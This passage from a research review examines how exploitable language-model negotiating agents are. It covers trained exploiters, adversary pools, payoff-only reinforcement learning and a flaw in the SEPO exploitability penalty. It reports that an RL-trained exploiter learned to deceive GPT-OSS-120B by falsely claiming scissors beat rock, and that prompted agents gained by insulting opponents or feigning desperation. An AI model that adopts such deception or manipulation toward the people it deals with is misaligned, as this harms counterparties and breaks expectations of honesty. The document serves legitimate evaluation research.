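With the tool, the gains against Haiku and Luna are statistically indistinguishable from zero. For the commercial models, the opponent needed to see only five replies to each prompt before choosing its action.

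The tool helps because the models are bad at choosing randomly without it. In a separate task with no opponent, Foster told them to choose one letter with a given probability. When that probability was two thirds, five of the six models chose the letter every time and Nemotron almost every time. In many replies in the game, the model calculated the equilibrium correctly and then looked for a reason to prefer one action. In one reply, Gemma noted that in equilibrium it would be flipping a coin, added "But since I have to pick one," and chose Top. The reasoning is much the same in each new conversation, so the choice is usually the same too. A random number lets the model vary its choice, for example by playing Top if the number is below 0.5. With the tool, the models' average error in the separate task fell from between 15 and 19 percentage points to 3 or less, close to what chance alone would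 produce.

A model given the tool may not use it, or may use it and still choose the wrong probabilities. Haiku asked for a number in nearly every game. Gemma asked in 98% of games when the top prize was twice the base, but when the prize was larger it asked in only 7% and kept playing Top. Nemotron nearly always asked, but as Column it played Left 31% of the time, when the equilibrium probability was 12.5%. Showing the models their earlier choices did not adequately replace the tool. When told to choose each letter half the time, five of the six switched letters in 80 to 99% of consecutive decisions, so an opponent could predict most choices from the one before.

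The score also depends on what the opponent can see. Without the tool, when the top prize was twice the base and the two actions were equally attractive, every model playing Row chose the action listed first in the prompt more than 96% of the time. The order was balanced across prompts, so the overall split was close to 50–50, as in equilibrium, and an opponent fitted to that split would have gained nothing. Foster's opponent knew the wording of each prompt and could predict almost every choice. Real opponents may not know that much, although they could learn from other copies of the same model, which tend to choose the same way.

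### Trained exploiters

A negotiation has too many possible situations for anyone to tabulate an agent's choices, so researchers can instead freeze the agent and train an exploiter against it. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) uses this method on Solly, an agent that learned the bluffing game Liar's Poker by self-play. In the three-player version, one exploiter played against two copies of Solly. It earned about 1 unit per round against an early version and about 0.25 against later ones. Solly may have become less exploitable, or its remaining weaknesses may have become harder for the exploiter to find. The exploiter's score is only a lower bound on Solly's exploitability, so it isn't enough to determine which explanation is correct.

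Piche and colleagues trained exploiters against language models in Trust-and-Split, their coin-splitting game. Two players divide 10 coins in each of 10 rounds. At the start of each round, each player privately receives a hand of rock, paper or scissors. The player with the winning hand values each coin at 10, and the other player values each coin at 1. The players take turns to send one message each, in which they can say anything, and then simultaneously state how many coins they want. If their demands add up to 10 or less, both get what they asked for. Otherwise, they share the coins in proportion to their demands. Both hands and both demands become public before the next round, so players can catch a lie and punish it later.

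If both players always demand all 10 coins, each gets 5. The player with the winning hand earns 50 and the other earns 5, so over many rounds each averages 27.5. If they honestly reveal their hands and leave all the coins to the player who values them more, that player earns 100 and each averages 50. But a player who always demands all the coins can exploit an honest partner, averaging 52.5 while the partner averages 25.

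The exploiter, a small Qwen model, did badly at first against GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. After about 50 training steps it began to take advantage of the larger model, and the gap between their rewards kept widening. These results are averages over three training runs.

The exploiter made its false claim that scissors beat rock in some conversations, for instance when both players knew that it held scissors and GPT-OSS-120B held rock. GPT-OSS-120B accepted the claim. In a transcript from Piche and colleagues, it worked through arithmetic without considering whether the other player might be deceiving it.

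The lie lowers GPT-OSS-120B's payoff far more than it raises the exploiter's. If both players demand everything in that round, the exploiter gets 5 and GPT-OSS-120B gets 50. If GPT-OSS-120B believes the lie completely and asks for nothing, the exploiter gets 10 and GPT-OSS-120B gets 0. An exploiter that maximises its own payoff will find this trick because of the extra 5, regardless of how much the target loses. To find the opponent that does the most damage, researchers would have to reward the exploiter for lowering the target's payoff.

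A similar run against GPT-5 nano, a small commercial model, also led to exploitation, starting after roughly 150 steps. Piche and colleagues did this run only once because of cost and API limits. A single run is enough to show that the weakness exists, but not how reliably the training works. Both targets ran at low reasoning effort. With more reasoning, they might have worked out that scissors do not beat rock, so the results may overstate how exploitable the same models are at higher settings.

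A failed exploiter is weaker evidence than a successful one. When Piche and colleagues trained exploiters against agents they had taught to reciprocate, the exploiters learned to cooperate instead. A larger exploiter, or one trained for longer, might still have exploited those agents.

### Fixed pools of opponents

Training an exploiter for every agent takes a lot of compute, so many researchers use a fixed list of adversarial strategies. *A Meta-Game Evaluation Framework for Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) includes three simple ones for a game in which two players divide items. Tough never accepts an offer and only proposes divisions that give it as much as possible. Soft accepts every offer, and Uniform picks at random among legal moves.

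Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues, in *Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining*, compared nine language-model negotiators with each other and with scripted and trained bargainers. They treated the choice of negotiator as a game, with payoffs taken from the resulting negotiations, and calculated its equilibria. The OpenAI models o3-mini and GPT-4o, both now old, had the lowest exploitability, while a bargainer called Tough exposed weaknesses in the Gemini and Claude models. Adding another negotiator to the comparison could change these rankings.

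Losing to Tough is not always a mistake. In a single negotiation, an agent does better to accept one of Tough's offers, because otherwise it gets nothing. Giving in becomes a problem later, when opponents learn that the agent does this and start to play Tough against it.

An agent can score zero against a sensible-looking pool and still be as exploitable as possible. Suppose it repeatedly plays rock, paper and scissors in that order. The pool contains one opponent that always plays rock, one that always plays paper, one that always plays scissors and one that plays at random. Over three rounds, each constant opponent wins, draws and loses once, and the random opponent also averages 0. But an opponent that plays paper, scissors and rock in turn wins every round, so the agent's exploitability is 1.

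The same problem affects exploit-pool advantage, which measures the adversaries' gains relative to a fair payoff and is the basis of Arumugam and colleagues' exploitability penalty. If the agent trains against the pool, its score can improve because it has learned to handle those particular opponents. It helps to test the agent against a second pool, as Murgoci and colleagues did when they played their poker agent against unfamiliar flawed players. But they wrote both sets of players by hand, and people who overlook a strategy when writing one set may overlook it in the other.

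### Hostile personas

The easiest test is to prompt another language model to behave badly. *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* (2024) found that models from the GPT-4 generation could raise their payoffs significantly by insulting the other side or pretending to be desperate. This gain gives a lower bound on the target's exploitability, but probably a low one, because the prompted model follows a scripted persona and has not learned what works against its target.

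A fall in the agent's payoff is harder to interpret. The buyer that Liu and colleagues trained did much worse against a seller that refused nearly everything. This shows how much damage a stubborn seller can do, but such a seller also misses out on profitable deals, so one who wants to make money would probably behave differently.

### How untrained negotiators give ground

Models can be exploitable before anyone trains them to negotiate. *Are LLM Agents Exploitable Negotiators?* (ICLR 2026) tests language models in auctions, markets and public goods games, where players decide how much to contribute to a shared pot. All of these games have known equilibria, so the models' results can be compared with them and the models can play against rational and adversarial opponents. The models conceded too much, gave way under pressure and were vulnerable to anchoring, in which an early number pulls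 the final deal toward it. They often reached inefficient outcomes even in simple games.

The matches against adversarial opponents are better evidence of exploitability than the deviations from equilibrium. In a standard public goods game, the equilibrium is for everyone to contribute nothing, so models that contribute count as deviating even when they all end up better off.

*LLM Rationalis?* (2025) reports that in a price negotiation, sellers played by several small OpenAI models often revealed the lowest price they would accept, even though their instructions forbade it. A buyer who knows this price can offer slightly more and refuse to go higher.

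In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) found that language models often failed to take advantage of knowing what the other side in a negotiation wanted. Agents played by Qwen3-235B negotiated ten terms of a car sale, including the price, delivery date and warranty. Each agent had private weights for the importance of each term, and in some conditions an agent also received a ranked summary of the other side's priorities. Cosentino and colleagues ran 100 negotiations per condition and repeated the experiments with DeepSeek-R1.

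When only the seller received this information, the buyer did better and the seller did worse than when neither side had it. In their written reasoning, the sellers identified the buyer's priorities early and accurately, but they then used the information to accommodate the buyer without reliably getting something they valued in return. A good negotiator who learned that the buyer cared about fast delivery would offer it in exchange for a higher price.

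Each side's score runs from 0, for the worst contract it could agree to, to 1, for its ideal contract. Giving both sides the information raised their combined score only from 1.096 to 1.148. Cosentino and colleagues also had agents write down, before each offer, what they would give and what they would ask for. Individual offers looked more strategic, but the final deals were no more efficient.

The final deals depended much more on the first price either side mentioned than on the agents' own weights. If the first price itself influenced the deals, an opponent could exploit this by opening with an extreme number, without learning anything about the agent's preferences. These experiments do not show how much such an opponent would gain, because both sides were copies of the same model and neither had trained to exploit the other.

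### Choosing a fair payoff

To measure how much an opponent has gained in a negotiation, researchers need to decide what it should have earned. Suppose a buyer has 50 dollars to spend, the seller's cost is 30, and they agree on 46. The buyer gains 4 dollars and the seller gains 16. If a fair price is the midpoint, 40, the seller has taken 6 dollars too much. If the reference is the buyer's payoff from walking away, the buyer is 4 dollars ahead and the seller has not exploited it. If the reference is the price the buyer usually pays, say 48, this seller has done worse than most. Under this last measure, a buyer that does badly against everyone can look hard to exploit.

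The midpoint is a reasonable benchmark when price is the only issue and the researcher knows both sides' limits. In the price negotiation from *LLM Rationalis?*, people settled at the midpoint of $230,000, while GPT-4.1-nano agents settled at about $228,500. By that benchmark, the buyer agent gained about $1,500, though this doesn't necessarily mean that it tried to exploit the seller.

Human results can also serve as a reference, but their usefulness depends on who takes part and what other references are available. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026) compares 216 people with several language models and with statistical agents built for the task. The people and the language models earned similar amounts within their own groups, but the statistical agents earned the most, so a language model that looks competent compared with the people would look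 weak compared with the statistical agents.

For deals with several terms, a common benchmark is the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains over walking away. Cosentino and colleagues measure how far each deal is from it. That distance can depend on whether a negotiation means a single round or the whole game. In a single round of Trust-and-Split, if no agreement is worth 0 to both players, the product is largest when each gets 5 coins. Repeating that split gives each player an average of 27.5 a round, the same as two greedy players earn. Applied to the whole game, the rule gives all the coins in each round to the player who values them more, and each player averages 50 a round. Greedy play therefore matches the benchmark for single rounds but earns each player 22.5 a round less than the benchmark for the whole game.

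## What training for payoff alone does to language-model agents

Researchers trained negotiators for payoff before large language models existed. Lewis and colleagues (2017), in *Deal or No Deal?*, trained small neural networks to imitate people dividing books, hats and balls that each side valued differently. They then used reinforcement learning to raise a network's own score against a frozen copy of the imitator. This agent bargained harder and scored more, and it sometimes pretended to want a worthless item so that it could concede it later, but people sometimes walked away from it without a deal. Kwon and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Design with Language Models*, had GPT-3 judge whether an agent in the same game negotiated in a requested style, such as stubborn or competitive, and used its verdict as the reward. Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024), in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play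 in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, repeatedly fine-tuned a language model on its own best games, which raised its scores with copies of itself and with people. Piche and colleagues note that Liao, Tomlin and Klein also found that models with up to 70 billion parameters struggled to follow instructions in such games, so a higher score may partly reflect more valid deals rather than better bargaining.

Higher returns, greed and exploitability need not occur together, although a common worry is that payoff-only training produces all three. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player that always defects is as greedy as a player can be, but it earns little from other defectors and is hard to exploit. In experiments on language models, payoff-only training also affects returns, greed and exploitability differently, and the effects depend heavily on the opponent in training.

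### Self-play in social dilemmas

Piche and colleagues trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with 4 to 8 billion parameters by self-play, using a version of GRPO that rewarded each agent only for its own payoff. The models played three games of ten rounds each. The first was the prisoner's dilemma, with the actions renamed A and B so the models would be less likely to recognise it. The second was Trust-and-Split, the coin-splitting game with private hands and messages. The third was Split No-Comm, in which the players divide hats, books and balls without talking. Each item is worth 1 or 10 to each player, and both can see all the values. Demands and sharing work as they do in Trust-and-Split.

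All the model families became greedy in all three games. In the prisoner's dilemma, every model started above 1 point a round, the payoff for mutual defection, and drifted down to it. In the other games, the Qwen models briefly earned more than two greedy players would, then fell back to that level. The Llama and Gemma models started with low scores and went straight to greedy play, so training raised their returns only to the same level. In Trust-and-Split, the agents told each other honestly which hands they held and then both demanded all the coins.

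A single round of Trust-and-Split shows why this happens. Suppose the player with the losing hand, who values each coin at 1, has been leaving all 10 coins to its partner, who values each at 10. If the player with the losing hand also demands all 10, each player gets 5 coins, so that player gains 5 points and its partner loses 50. Payoff-only training rewards the player's gain without penalising it for the partner's loss, so the player becomes more likely to make the demand. The partner learns to do the same when it has the losing hand. The reward also includes later rounds, so the demand could become unprofitable, but only if the partner already punishes greed.

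Piche and colleagues also tried payoff-only training with stored past versions of the agent as additional opponents. The agent still became greedy in all three runs of each game. More varied opponents do not help if none of them punishes greed.

They then trained agents on the sum of both players' payoffs. With this reward, the demand for all the coins has a net cost of 45 points, so training discourages it. The table gives the average payoffs per round in Trust-and-Split over eight training runs of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model:

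| Pairing | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| **Own payoff against own payoff** | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| **Summed payoffs against summed payoffs** | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| **Summed payoffs against own payoff** | 17.5 | 50.6 |

The agents trained on summed payoffs earned almost the maximum of 50 each when they played together, but averaged only 17.5 against greedy agents. A fully honest agent would average 25 against greedy agents, so the trained agents must sometimes have claimed too little even when the coins were worth 10 to them.

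The greedy agents, by contrast, are hard to exploit. Under the sharing rule, a player who demands all 10 coins gets at least 5, whatever the other player says or does. A coin is worth 5.5 on average, so this player's average payoff cannot fall below 27.5. No policy can guarantee more, because an opponent who always demands everything limits any player to 5 coins a round. Always demanding everything therefore guarantees the game's maximin value and would score perfectly on a worst-case measure. The agents trained on summed payoffs fell 10 points short of 27.5.

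In this game, agents trained for payoff alone earned low returns but had little exposure to exploitation, while agents trained for joint welfare were exploitable. The same pattern appears in Split No-Comm with simple hand-written players. Two cooperators, who always leave each item to whoever values it more, would average 127.5 points each, while two greedy players average 82.5. When a cooperator meets a greedy player, the cooperator gets 68.3 and the greedy player 141.7.

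### Returns against a fixed opponent

Payoffs can rise much further when the opponent stays the same. Liu and colleagues trained a buyer that reached an average reward of 0.77 against the seller it practised against. Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-parameter model without special training, scored 0.34 against the same seller. The buyer learned from about 30,000 negotiations, with 512 in each of 60 updates.

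The buyer's progress was uneven. Before training, it usually opened close to its budget, and in one transcript it told the seller its maximum. During the first 12 updates it learned to open much lower, and its reward rose. Between updates 12 and 20, the sellers refused its low offers so often that fewer negotiations ended in a deal than at any other time in training, and its reward stalled. The buyer then raised its opening offers slightly, and deals became more frequent again. After update 30 it lowered its opening offers again, but about 90% of negotiations still ended in a deal.

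Liu and colleagues attribute the last stage to better persuasion. The buyer may also have learned what this particular seller would accept. In the transcript where the buyer opens at 10 dollars, the seller immediately replies that it cannot go below 30, although its cost is about 23. Such an opening offer is useful whether or not the buyer is persuasive, because it makes the seller name a price close to its cost. The trained buyer also did far better than its untrained version against the GPT-5.4 seller, which suggests that at least some of the skill transfers.

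Tabacof and Joglekar found smaller gains in a broader test. They trained four sizes of Gemma 4, a family of open models, to sell contracts with seven to ten terms. The seller's main reward was the value of the contract to itself, from 0 for the worst possible contract to 1 for the best, with −0.3 for no deal and small deductions for badly formatted or long negotiations. Its practice buyers were GPT-5.4-mini in 80% of negotiations and GPT-5.5 in the rest. Each seller then faced the same 1,152 negotiations with two unfamiliar buyers, GPT-5.6-Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. These are the average scores before training, after 104 updates at a standard learning rate and after 56 updates at three times that rate:

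| Seller size (billion parameters) | Untrained | Standard rate | Tripled rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2.3** | 0.422 | 0.424 | 0.460 |
| **4.5** | 0.429 | 0.453 | 0.518 |
| **12** | 0.525 | 0.588 | 0.601 |
| **31** | 0.542 | 0.620 | 0.623 |

The smallest model learned almost nothing at the standard learning rate but improved at a higher one, so its size did not prevent it from learning. The table does not establish that size itself makes training work, because the two larger models also have a different architecture and used more computing power, and each seller had only one training run. Results were weaker on a used-car sale, a type of contract the sellers had not practised. Only two of the eight trained sellers improved on it by more than the margin of error, although the test was small.

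The same two commercial models scored 0.515 (Claude) and 0.504 (GPT-5.6-Terra) as sellers. The trained 12-billion-parameter seller beat both, but so did its untrained version, by a narrower margin. Comparing the trained seller only with the commercial models would therefore exaggerate the effect of training.

### When reinforcement learning lowers the agent's share

In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026), reinforcement learning made agents settle for a smaller share of the gains. The agents haggled over the price of one product for up to ten rounds, making binding offers separately from their messages. Bergemann and colleagues first used supervised fine-tuning to teach Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters to imitate negotiations between two copies of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. They then trained the models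 with GRPO against a frozen GPT-4.1, randomly assigning them the role of buyer or seller.

Fine-tuning roughly doubled the agents' share of the gains in most of the deals they made, but usually reduced the number of deals. Reinforcement learning reversed both effects. Multiplying the percentage of feasible deals an agent closed by its share of the gains in them gives its approximate average payoff, as a percentage of the gains available. Before any training, the 14-billion-parameter seller closed 97.3% of feasible deals with GPT-4.1 and kept 39.4% of the gains, for an average of about 38%. After fine-tuning it closed only 49.3%. Even if it kept 68% of the gains in those deals, the highest share reported for fine-tuned sellers in any price range, its average would have been below 34%. After reinforcement learning it closed 99% and kept 40.2%, for an average of about 40%, because the additional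 deals more than made up for its smaller share of each.

The 8-billion-parameter buyer, by contrast, earned less after reinforcement learning, even against GPT-4.1, the opponent it had trained with. It closed 69.8% of feasible deals both after fine-tuning and after reinforcement learning, but its share of the gains in those deals fell from 40.8% to 20.4%. Its average payoff therefore halved, from about 28% of the available gains to 14%.

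Bergemann and colleagues blame the reward, which can be positive for a deal but gives nothing for the outcome when the agent walks away. This cannot be the whole explanation, because Liu and colleagues also gave their buyer 0 for walking away, and it learned to capture 84% of the gains in the deals it made. In the bilateral-trade study, the agent's share of the gains accounted for at most 1 point out of a possible 2.5. The rest came from correct formatting, working commands and consistency. An agent lost points if it accepted a worse offer than one it had turned down earlier, which it could avoid by accepting the first offer. The training also penalised the model for moving away from its fine-tuned version, while Liu and colleagues used no such penalty. The studies had different opponents and models too, so we can't tell from them which difference mattered most. But a fall in payoff under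 the bilateral-trade study's mixed reward is poor evidence about payoff-only training.

The fine-tuned agents also got larger shares against o3-mini, a model they had not bargained with in training. For example, fine-tuning raised the 8-billion-parameter seller's share of the gains in its deals with o3-mini from 24.8% to 64.8%. Imitation can therefore also produce tougher bargaining, and here it worked better than reinforcement learning for the small buyer but worse for the larger seller.

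### Where the extra payoff comes from

An agent can raise its payoff by taking more from the other side or by finding deals that suit both. When agents negotiate only a price, they can do the second mostly by closing more deals. The contracts in Tabacof and Joglekar's study give them more ways to do this. Some terms, such as the price, only move value between the parties, but others may matter a lot to one party and little to the other, so both can gain by trading concessions.

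For the two larger sellers at the standard learning rate, nearly all the improvement came at the buyer's expense. In negotiations that ended in a deal both before and after training, the buyer's loss was 88% of the seller's gain for the 12-billion-parameter model and 93% for the 31-billion-parameter one. At the tripled rate, the buyer lost about half as much as the seller gained, and the two sides' combined value rose. The mildest case was the 4.5-billion-parameter seller at the standard rate, which gained 0.024 per deal while the average buyer lost nothing. At the other extreme, the 2.3-billion-parameter seller trained at ten times the standard rate gained 0.105 per deal, and the buyer lost the same amount.

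All these sellers had the same payoff-based reward, so such a reward does not always lead to greed. A seller can gain by giving the buyer something the buyer values more, and the reward reinforces this if the seller tries it during training. A contract includes both sides of the exchange in the same deal, whereas in Trust-and-Split an agent that leaves coins to its partner has to wait for a later round to be repaid, and may never be.

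After training at the tripled learning rate, the larger sellers also named specific terms in their first message more often. The share of negotiations in which they did so rose from 2.4% to 76.6% for the 12-billion-parameter model and from 26% to 99.7% for the 31-billion-parameter model. The average opening would have been worth about 0.75 to the seller, about 0.13 more than the final deals. This looks like anchoring, which also had a strong effect on the agents that Cosentino and colleagues studied. But anchoring may not be the main cause of the gains, because the 4.5-billion-parameter seller improved the most at this learning rate and named terms at the start in only 20.7% of negotiations.

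### Are the trained negotiators easier to exploit?

Liu and colleagues tested their buyer against more kinds of opponent than the other negotiation studies did. The rewards and deal rates in the table are their figures, and the last column is an estimate of the seller's average share of the gains. The two sides' shares of any deal add up to 1, so the seller's average is roughly the deal rate minus the buyer's average reward, with a small correction for penalties.

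| Seller | Untrained buyer's reward | Trained buyer's reward | Trained buyer's deal rate | Seller's estimated share against trained buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary** | 0.01 | 0.77 | 92% | 0.15 |
| **Begging** | −0.02 | 0.70 | 77% | 0.07 |
| **Insulting** | −0.16 | 0.50 | 73% | 0.23 |
| **Unyielding** | −0.37 | 0.12 | 40% | 0.27 |
| **GPT-5.4** | −0.27 | 0.41 | 75% | 0.34 |

The trained buyer did better than the untrained one against every seller in the table, but its reward fell more when the seller was unyielding rather than ordinary, by 0.65 compared with 0.38. It therefore looks more vulnerable than the untrained buyer when losses are measured from each buyer's usual payoff, but less vulnerable when rewards are compared with the payoff for walking away. The second comparison is more useful for choosing between the two buyers, because the trained one was the better choice against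 every seller.

Training also removed an obvious weakness. With GPT-5.4 as the seller, the untrained buyer offered more than its budget in 32.4% of negotiations, which a seller could have exploited by holding out. The trained buyer never went over budget against GPT-5.4, and against the unyielding seller the rate fell from 36.7% to 1.2%. The buyer learned to stay within budget in the first few updates because it was penalised for going over.

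The last column shows that begging did not raise the seller's earnings. The insulting and unyielding sellers both earned more than the ordinary one, even though the unyielding seller lost more than half of its sales. A seller that refused nearly everything but accepted the buyer's last offer might earn considerably more, since it would keep the high prices and lose fewer deals.

Nobody optimised these personas to beat this buyer. Each was the same model the buyer had trained against, with a short paragraph added to its instructions. A trained exploiter can find tricks that nobody would think to put in a persona, such as claiming that scissors beat rock, so robustness to personas is weaker evidence than robustness to an exploiter. Liu and colleagues' results show that payoff training can make a buyer do better against ordinary and difficult sellers, but they don't show whether the buyer becomes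 more exploitable by the seller best able to beat it.

The bilateral-trade study shows harm more clearly. In half of its tests, the seller's cost was above the buyer's limit, so any deal would leave at least one side worse off. Against o3-mini, the 8-billion-parameter seller agreed to sell at a loss in 16 of 400 such negotiations (4%) before training, 1 (0.25%) after fine-tuning and 26 (6.5%) after reinforcement learning. The rise from 1 to 26 is too large to be chance, but the difference between 16 and 26 might be. Against GPT-4.1, the rate went from 4% to 0.5% and back to 4%. The 14-billion-parameter seller hardly ever sold at a loss at any stage, so reinforcement learning did not have the same effect on both models.

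The small seller probably accepted loss-making deals because its outcome score was 0 whether it sold at a loss or walked away. Liu and colleagues' buyer, by contrast, received a heavy penalty for exceeding its budget. Bergemann and colleagues recommend adding an explicit penalty for deals below the seller's limit. The loss-making deals occurred even though o3-mini was not trying to exploit the seller, so an opponent that looked for this weakness could probably find more of them.

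Tabacof and Joglekar's reward could be exploited in a different way. Their seller gets −0.3 for no deal and at least 0 for even the worst contract, apart from the small deductions. A seller that maximises this reward should therefore prefer a terrible contract to none, and a buyer who refused to move could in principle exploit this preference. The 31-billion-parameter seller closed every deal in the tests, before and after training. This could mean that it negotiates well or that it cannot refuse a bad deal, and the two test buyers were not instructed to find out which.

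Training at ten times the standard rate improved the small seller's score against GPT-5.6-Terra by 0.112 but made no measurable difference against Claude. The seller had learned to repeat its demands. In failed negotiations, it made another counteroffer without conceding anything in 95% of its turns. Across all its negotiations, 91.6% of its messages also included stray fragments of the code it used to submit offers. These faults show that the seller's approach did not work on Claude, but not that Claude exploited the seller. The 31-billion-parameter seller trained at the tripled rate opened 78% of its negotiations in the used-car scenario by speaking as though it were the buyer, yet its average score in that scenario was still slightly above the untrained model's.

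### What decides the outcome

Piche and colleagues provide the clearest comparison, because they trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on the same game, for payoff alone, against different opponents. In self-play, the agent became greedy and earned 27.5 a round. Against a frozen GPT-OSS-120B, it learned to deceive and its payoff kept rising. Against frozen agents that had learned to reciprocate through a method called Advantage Alignment, it learned to cooperate. What the agent learned therefore depended on which behaviour raised its payoff against each opponent.

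Training against a fixed opponent can produce large gains because the target is stable, but it also lets the agent develop habits that other opponents would punish. In self-play, both sides adapt, so a habit that a copy can punish may not last. But the copies may also settle on behaviour that is bad for both.

Whether that happens depends on the game. A zero-sum game has no joint gains to destroy. A copy of the agent that discovers a weakness gains exactly what the agent loses, so training for payoff also pushes the agent to fix the weakness. In a social dilemma, the same pressure can lead to an equilibrium that is safe but has low payoffs, as it did in the prisoner's dilemma and Trust-and-Split. Haggling over a price lies in between, because a buyer who is too greedy loses the deal.

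Repeated play can make cooperation worthwhile, but the agents in Piche and colleagues' self-play experiments became greedy even though they met for ten rounds and could see each other's past choices. Repetition affects what an agent learns only if its training opponents respond to its earlier behaviour. In the other studies, each negotiation was independent of the previous ones, so the agents never trained against opponents who remembered their earlier bluffs.

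Whether greed is safe also depends on what players get when they disagree. In Trust-and-Split it is safe because two players who both demand everything still get half the coins each. If they got nothing instead, two greedy agents would average 0, and any opponent could hold a greedy agent to 0 by demanding everything too. Liu and colleagues' buyer faced something closer to this second version. When its demands grew too extreme, sellers refused them, and it had to learn to concede.

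## Adding exploitability to the reward as a penalty

Training on payoff alone corrects only the weaknesses that an agent's practice opponents exploit. One remedy is to measure how much a set of adversaries can take from the agent and subtract that amount from its reward. Arumugam and colleagues do this in Safe Equilibrium Policy Optimization (SEPO), which they tested on two small open models, Gemma 4 E4B and Qwen 3.5-4B. The objective is reasonable, but the penalty cancels out in the training algorithm as printed, so it doesn't affect what the agent learns.

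### The objective and its opponents

SEPO is meant to find the policy π that maximises

$$J(\pi) = u(\pi) - \lambda_e\, e(\pi) - \lambda_c\, c(\pi) - \lambda_x\, x(\pi)$$

Here u is the agent's average payoff against a pool of training opponents, e is its exploitability, c is its tendency to collude and x is the harm it does to others. Each λ is a penalty weight. In the prisoner's dilemma λ_e is 2.4, so one extra point a round for the adversaries reduces the agent's reward as much as losing 2.4 points of its own payoff.

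The exploitability term is an exploit-pool advantage:

$$e(\pi) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{E}|} \sum_{o \in \mathcal{E}} \left[ u(o, \pi) - u_{\text{fair}} \right]$$

where 𝓔 is the pool of adversaries, u(o, π) is what adversary o earns against the agent and u_fair is a fair payoff, such as an even split in a negotiation. The collusion term is the rate at which the agent joins in harmful coordination with a partner that invites it, though Arumugam and colleagues give no formula for it. The externality term depends on the game. It is the shortfall in joint payoff in the prisoner's dilemma, inefficient allocation in the auction and the breakdown rate in negotiations.

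All the opponents are simple scripts:

| Game | Training pool | Exploit pool | Collusive pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner's dilemma, 8 rounds** | Tit-for-tat, a forgiving version of it, a mixed strategy, grim trigger (defects forever after one defection) | Always defect, alternate | Always cooperate |
| **Auction, 6 rounds** | Truthful, conservative, shaded and adaptive bidders | Always bid high | Collude on low bids |
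| **Single-issue negotiation, 4 rounds** | Demand 5, demand 6, concede, demand 8 | Demand 7, demand 8 | Demand 5 |
| **Multi-issue negotiation, 4 rounds** | Fair, tit-for-tat, concede | Greedy, hardball | Fair |
| **Kuhn poker, 6 hands** | Near-equilibrium, tight, loose | Near-equilibrium, always bet | None |

Four strategies in Arumugam and colleagues' list appear in two pools, although they state that each strategy belongs to exactly one and call any overlap a bug because it sends the agent conflicting signals. One of the four is the negotiator that always demands 8 of the 10 points, so the agent can either take the remaining 2 or get nothing. The payoff term rewards the agent for taking the 2, while the exploitability term penalises it for letting the opponent have 8.

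Averaging over adversaries also lets the agent make up for losing to one by beating another. To prevent this, SEPO calculates each adversary's gain separately before averaging, but if they all play the same number of games, this gives the same result as pooling the games. Penalising only the largest gain would solve the problem.

Despite its name, the externality term mostly measures losses to the players themselves. When talks break down, for example, both negotiators lose the gains from a deal. The seller in the auction is the closest to an outsider, and earns less if the bidders collude to keep prices low. The results tables have no column for collusion, so they do not show whether SEPO reduces it.

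### One training step

Training starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate scripted players from thousands of example games. Each step of reinforcement learning then goes as follows:

1. Pick a training opponent, such as tit-for-tat.
2. Play separate games against the exploit and collusive pools, and calculate a single penalty, P = λ_e e + λ_c c + λ_x x.
3. Play several full games against the training opponent and record the agent's payoff in every round.
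4. Subtract P from each of these payoffs to get the rewards.
5. For each round, subtract the mean reward across the games and divide by the standard deviation, as in GRPO. This gives the advantages.
6. Make actions with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely, while limiting how far the model moves from its fine-tuned version.

Step 3 uses two games in the main text and four in the appendix. The code has already been released according to the abstract, but will be released on publication according to the reproducibility section. The problems described here concern only the printed algorithm, which may differ from the actual program.

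### Why a shared penalty cancels

Suppose the agent plays two games against the same opponent and averages 3 points a round in the first and 1 in the second. After the penalty, the rewards are 3 − P and 1 − P, with a mean of 2 − P. Subtracting the mean gives

$$(3 - P) - (2 - P) = 1 \qquad \text{and} \qquad (1 - P) - (2 - P) = -1$$

P has disappeared. The standard deviation is 1 with or without it, because lowering both rewards by the same amount does not change how far apart they are. The advantages are therefore 1 and −1 whether P is 0 or 1,000, and the update is the same as in payoff-only training. The same happens with any number of attempts G:

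$$(u_i - P) - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} (u_j - P) = u_i - \bar{u}$$

P cancels because GRPO subtracts the mean, so it still cancels if the division by the standard deviation is removed. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) proposes a variant without that division, called Dr. GRPO. Another variant compares each attempt with the mean of the others. P cancels there too, because the advantages are the same up to a constant factor, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) proves more generally that any reward shared by the whole group has no effect in GRPO.

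### Comparing the games round by round

Arumugam and colleagues recognise that a shared penalty cancels when each game gets a single reward. They argue that it no longer cancels when they compare games round by round, because payoffs differ between rounds. But each comparison is between games in the same round, and these all have the same penalty P, so the penalty still cancels.

The table shows the first three rounds of two games against tit-for-tat, with P = 1.2. The agent always cooperates in game A but defects in round 2 of game B.

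| Round | Payoffs (A, B) | Rewards after penalty (A, B) | Advantages (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 3, 3 | 1.8, 1.8 | 0, 0 |
| **2** | 3, 5 | 1.8, 3.8 | −1, 1 |
| **3** | 3, 0 | 1.8, −1.2 | 1, −1 |

The advantages would be the same without the penalty. In round 2, for example, payoffs of 3 and 5 have a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 1, which again gives −1 and 1.

Comparing round by round also makes defection more likely, even though defecting lowers the agent's total over the three rounds from 9 points in game A to 8 in game B. This happens because the update credits each action only with the payoff from its own round, and tit-for-tat does not retaliate until the next one. The loss from defecting in round 2 is therefore attributed to the agent's decision to cooperate in round 3. In a social dilemma, this kind of credit favours greedy actions even when they lower the agent's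 return. *GameTalk* (Conchello Vendrell, Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar, 2026) instead trains language models with rewards that depend on the whole conversation, so an action can get credit for its later effects.
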